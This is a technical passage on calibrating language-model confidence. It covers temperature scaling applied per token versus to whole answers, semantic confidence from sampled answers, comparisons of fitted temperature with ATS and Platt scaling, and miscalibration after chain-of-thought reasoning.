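The fitted temperature also depends on what counts as a right answer. Shen and colleagues marked a written answer as correct if it shared any word with the reference answer. Under that rule, "the Treaty of Paris" would be marked correct when the right answer is "the Treaty of Versailles".

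Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, another 15% are wrong but share a word with the reference, and the model always outputs "yes" with a logit gap of 3.

| Labels | Measured accuracy | Best temperature | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 7.40 | 0.60 |
| Any shared word | 0.75 | 2.73 | 0.75 |

With the loose labels, the scaled confidence is calibrated to the chance that the answer shares a word with the reference. It overstates the chance that the answer is right by 15 points, yet an ECE computed with the same labels would be zero. Thermometer's predictor also learned from such labels, so its low ECE on reading comprehension partly reflects how well it predicts overlap. The rule can also mark correct answers wrong, such as "JFK" when the reference is "John Kennedy".

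To measure semantic confidence, a program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning regardless of wording, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If 7 of 10 answers mean Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. This requires several runs per question and a reliable way to decide which answers mean the same thing. When the temperature controls the sampling, changing it can also change which answer is most common.

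### Scaling tokens and scaling whole answers

Dividing the logits by T at every token differs from applying T to whole answers. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Ten answers then have a probability of 0.06 each, and one has a probability of 0.40.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 at each token | T = 2 on whole answers |
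|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answers that start with A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| The answer that starts with B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Entropy over the eleven answers | 2.05 | 1.96 | 2.34 |

Token-wise scaling moves the probabilities of A and B, 0.6 and 0.4, closer together. The endings after A are already equally likely, so they stay that way. Whole-answer scaling acts on all eleven answers at once, so B's answer, which is by far the most likely, loses probability to the other ten.

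A higher temperature can therefore raise confidence under either kind of scaling. If the ten A answers are different wordings of one meaning, whole-answer scaling raises the confidence in that meaning from 0.60 to 0.79. If they have different meanings, the B answer is the model's most likely answer, and token-wise scaling raises the confidence in it from 0.40 to 0.45.

This matters for undoing preference tuning because, in the ideal case described earlier, the temperature that restores the reference model applies to whole answers. Suppose tuning has sharpened a reference model by a factor of 2 and produced the probabilities in the first column. The last column then shows the reference model's probabilities. Token-wise scaling at T = 2 raises the probability of B's answer from 0.40 to 0.45, further from the reference model's 0.21.

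The entropy row shows the same effect as the two-token example from Mattei and Loureiro. Token-wise scaling raises the entropy of the first token from 0.67 to 0.69, but it also makes the opening with only one continuation more likely. The average entropy of the ending therefore falls from 1.38 to 1.27, which lowers the total. Whole-answer scaling can't lower the total, because it treats all the answers as options in one softmax.

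Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call token-wise temperature scaling myopic. In their example, a model chooses between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 goes to irrelevant answers, which a user might lower the temperature to suppress. If the irrelevant answers count as a single option, token-wise scaling at T = 0.5 gives each "tap" answer 0.39 and "close door" 0.20, only because the two "tap" answers share a first word. Whole-answer scaling at the same temperature gives all three 0.32.

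Computing the whole-answer version exactly would require a sum over every possible text, which is out of reach for all but the shortest answers. Shih and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model to imitate it. Each training text $x$ gets a weight of

$$w_T(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1-T}{T}\log p(x) - b\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is the original model's probability for the text and $b$ is a constant that keeps the weights near 1. At T = 2 the weight is proportional to one over the square root of $p(x)$. In the example with eleven answers, each A answer gets about 2.6 times the weight of B's, which turns 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.79 and 0.21.

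For long texts, $p(x)$ varies enormously, and so do the weights. Shih and colleagues approximate the method by capping the weights and counting only a limited number of tokens ahead. This approximation raised GPT-2's accuracy on multiple-choice analogies by 10% compared with token-wise scaling. They aimed to improve text generated at low temperatures, so the gain is not evidence that the method improves calibration.

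Someone who already has sampled answers and their log-probabilities could apply the same weights to the samples without any training. But with only ten samples, one very unlikely answer could dominate the result at a high temperature.

### When semantic confidence needs no correction

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are often semantically calibrated without temperature scaling. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the smallest.

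Pretraining rewards predicting tokens, not meanings, so this result needs an explanation. Suppose that, for each question in a set, a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of that meaning by about 0.64 and rescaling, which would bring the 70% down to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

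The rest of their account is a conjecture. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. The improvement in question should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. They prove weaker versions of both steps and test the overall prediction experimentally. In one test, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. On grade-school maths problems, the models whose answers were easier to predict also had lower calibration errors.

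Preference tuning uses a different objective, so the account gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through DPO was much worse calibrated. Across the whole experiment, the miscalibrated instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident.

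Their theory also suggests why a token temperature corrects calibration imperfectly. The ideal correction changes the probability of a meaning without changing the relative probabilities of its wordings, but a token temperature flattens the distributions over both meanings and wordings.

### One temperature against more flexible corrections

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, by Tom Lamb and colleagues, tests how well token-level corrections repair semantic confidence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The models answered short questions from memory (TriviaQA and Natural Questions) and from a supplied passage (SQuAD). For each dataset, Lamb and colleagues fitted each correction on about 60,000 questions, then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 test questions. A separate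 language model grouped the answers by meaning.

They scored the groups in seven ways and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. "Likelihood" means the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

| Measure | Score for a group of answers |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Number of answers |
| Likelihood-based | Sum of their likelihoods |
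| Mean likelihood | Average of their likelihoods |
| Bayesian | Product of their likelihoods, times the group's share of answers |
| Tempered Bayesian | The Bayesian score raised to a power |
| Gibbs | Product of their likelihoods raised to a power, times the group's share |
| Internal consistency | Sum of their likelihoods, reduced according to the entropy of the likelihoods within the group |

They compared a single fitted temperature with ATS, Platt scaling, and two fixed temperatures used in earlier studies, 0.5 and 1. Platt scaling here means vector scaling over the whole vocabulary. The next table shows the results for the empirical measure. The error is ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin.

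| Model | Dataset | Fitted T | Error, "T = 1" | Error, "T = 0.5" | Error, fitted T | Error, Platt | Error, ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
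| Qwen | Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Qwen | SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Ministral | TriviaQA | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Ministral | Natural Questions | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Ministral | SQuAD | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

On the questions answered from memory, the single fitted temperature beat ATS and Platt scaling in all six cases, often with less than half the error of ATS. On SQuAD, it did worse than both fixed temperatures and Platt scaling for every model. The models answered about 95% of SQuAD questions correctly and were already well calibrated on them. For Llama, the fitted temperature also gave the worst Brier score on SQuAD, 0.067 against 0.058 for ATS and 0.051 to 0.056 for the other methods.

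The single fitted temperature was also usually better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen on SQuAD, it gave an AUROC of 0.726 with the empirical measure, compared with at most 0.618 at either fixed temperature. Lamb and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups, could flag wrong answers. For Qwen on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.853 with the single temperature and 0.843 with ATS. On SQuAD, the figures were 0.780 and 0.579. One exception was Ministral on Natural Questions, where the single temperature had an AUROC of 0.728 and Platt scaling had 0.749.

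Lamb and colleagues conclude that one optimised temperature improves both calibration and separation, which is fair for questions answered from memory. Their marking is somewhat lenient, since they count a question as correct if any of up to four answers from the top group matches the reference, but they mark every method the same way.

#### Does the lead depend on the loss?

Unlike Xie and colleagues, Lamb and colleagues fitted every method with both cross-entropy and selective smoothing, then chose between the two fits by Brier score on validation questions. ATS was therefore fitted with the same losses as the single temperature, and it still did worse.

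The chosen loss can differ between methods, so that is not quite a comparison under the same loss. The paper plots the results for each loss separately, but its tables contain only the chosen versions, so they don't show how much of the lead remains when both methods use cross-entropy or both use selective smoothing.

The choice of loss affects the temperature. For Llama on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature is 1.63 for the likelihood-based measure and 1.26 for the empirical one. The fit doesn't use the measure, so the difference must come from which loss and smoothing weight did best on the validation questions. Across all seven measures, the fitted temperatures range from 1.00 to 2.41.

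#### A problem with the fixed temperatures

The two fixed-temperature columns are hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. For Llama on Natural Questions, the error at "T = 1" is 0.356. Raising the temperature to 2.00 reduces the error to 0.057, as expected for an overconfident model. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should then increase the error, but the table shows it falling to 0.158.

Swapped labels would explain this. For Ministral on TriviaQA, a temperature of 1.18 gives an error of 0.064, almost the same as the error in the column labelled 0.5 and far from the one in the column labelled 1. The Platt scaling results also suggest swapped labels. Lamb and colleagues trained Platt scaling with a very small learning rate, so it may have changed the models little, and its errors are within 0.01 of those in the column labelled 0.5 in all six Llama and Qwen rows.

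If the labels are swapped, the unscaled models were much better calibrated than they appear. Llama would have improved from 0.158 to 0.057 on Natural Questions, and Ministral would not have improved at all on TriviaQA. Rerunning the published code at both settings would show whether the labels are swapped. The comparison with ATS doesn't depend on them.

#### Why ATS did worse

Lamb and colleagues argue that ATS overfits to filler tokens because it can reduce its loss by adjusting their temperatures separately, which is impossible with a single temperature. As evidence, they report that ATS often reached almost zero training loss, while the single temperature had a higher training loss but better semantic confidence.

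Temperature scaling keeps the order of the tokens, so a reference token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, and a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, at any temperature. An average loss near zero is possible only if the model already predicts almost every scored token correctly, which suggests that easy tokens do dominate the training text. The low loss doesn't show that the temperatures on those tokens caused the poor results. Resetting those temperatures to 1 and measuring semantic confidence again would test that.

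The result also applies to a particular use of ATS. Lamb and colleagues trained it on questions from the dataset they tested it on, whereas Xie and colleagues trained it on general chat data for use on unfamiliar tasks. A single temperature looks like the better choice when questions from the target dataset are available for training.

### After a chain of thought

A reasoning model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) has often settled the answer before the model reaches the answer token, so the model only has to copy it. The probability of that token can be close to 1 even if another attempt at the same question would produce a different answer.

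For a question $x$, the overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

The final token's probability is $p(a \mid x, r)$, which depends on the one reasoning text $r$ that the model happened to write. Suppose 7 of 10 reasoning texts lead to A and 3 lead to B, each with a final-token probability of 0.999. The model appears almost certain in any single run, but it answers A only about 70% of the time.

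A temperature of about 8.2 would turn 0.999 into 0.70. It would do the same on a question where all ten texts lead to A, because the final token has the same probability there. Scaling can match average confidence to accuracy, and so lower ECE, without distinguishing a well-supported conclusion from one reached by luck.

Small differences in probability between near-certain tokens could still be informative. At the same temperature, 0.9999 becomes 0.76 and 0.999999 becomes 0.84. Computing AUROC on the unscaled log-odds would show whether such differences track correctness before anyone fits a temperature.

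#### How certain the final token is

Reasoning models differ a good deal in how concentrated their answer probabilities are. Müller and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer letter in open models from five developers. In gpt-oss and Magistral, the reasoning settled on one option early, and nearly all the probability was on a single letter. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning compared several options, and the probabilities stayed spread out. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were calibrated about as well as their base models or better, although they wrote much longer texts.

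Müller and colleagues hypothesize that differences in training are responsible, but they had no access to the training details. They did not include temperature scaling in their comparison. Their results suggest that it would have more usable information in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 than in gpt-oss, but don't show how well it would perform in any of them.

They also tested four ways of scoring long answers, using 685,000 responses. Only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated, which fits the earlier finding that self-consistency beat base-model confidence on Qwen3. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately, with ten reasoned responses per option.

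One of their summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, can overstate how well the method calibrates a model. A model whose accuracy is always 20 points below its confidence would have a perfect correlation. They also report ECE and calibration plots, which are better evidence.

#### When repeated reasoning is miscalibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement between sampled answers can be a badly calibrated measure of confidence after a chain of thought, at least in mathematics. Base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, their most common answer after reasoning was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on the same problems and overconfident on harder ones.

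Their theory predicts miscalibration for answers reached by reasoning, but not whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its answer beforehand, so pretraining can't easily adjust the probabilities of the final answers.

Correcting this underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which can be applied to each answer's share of the samples without changing how they are drawn. Suppose four answers have shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the leading answer is right 95% of the time on such questions. At T = 0.25, each share is raised to the fourth power and rescaled, and the leading share becomes 0.95. This is a form of whole-answer scaling, so the leading answer stays the same. However, if all the samples agree, the confidence stays at 1, and the harder problems would need a temperature above 1.

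*BALAR* (2026) includes a related test of its system, in which a language model gathers information through dialogue while the system keeps a probability for each possible answer. The researchers scaled these probabilities with temperatures fitted by leave-one-out, which holds out one example at a time and fits on the rest. Scaling improved all three of their measures for every combination of model and benchmark.

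On the iCraft-MD benchmark, every fitted temperature was above 1, and scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 1.4 to 6.0. On the AR-DC benchmark, every fitted temperature was below 1, and the improvements were smaller. A temperature fitted on one benchmark would therefore have moved confidence in the wrong direction on the other.

The scaled probabilities also don't always apply to the answer the user receives, because BALAR writes that answer with a final call to the language model. On iCraft-MD, the written answer was consistently more accurate than the answer with the highest probability. A temperature fitted to the system's internal probabilities calibrates the top-ranked answer, so the written answer needs a separate calibration check on labelled questions.
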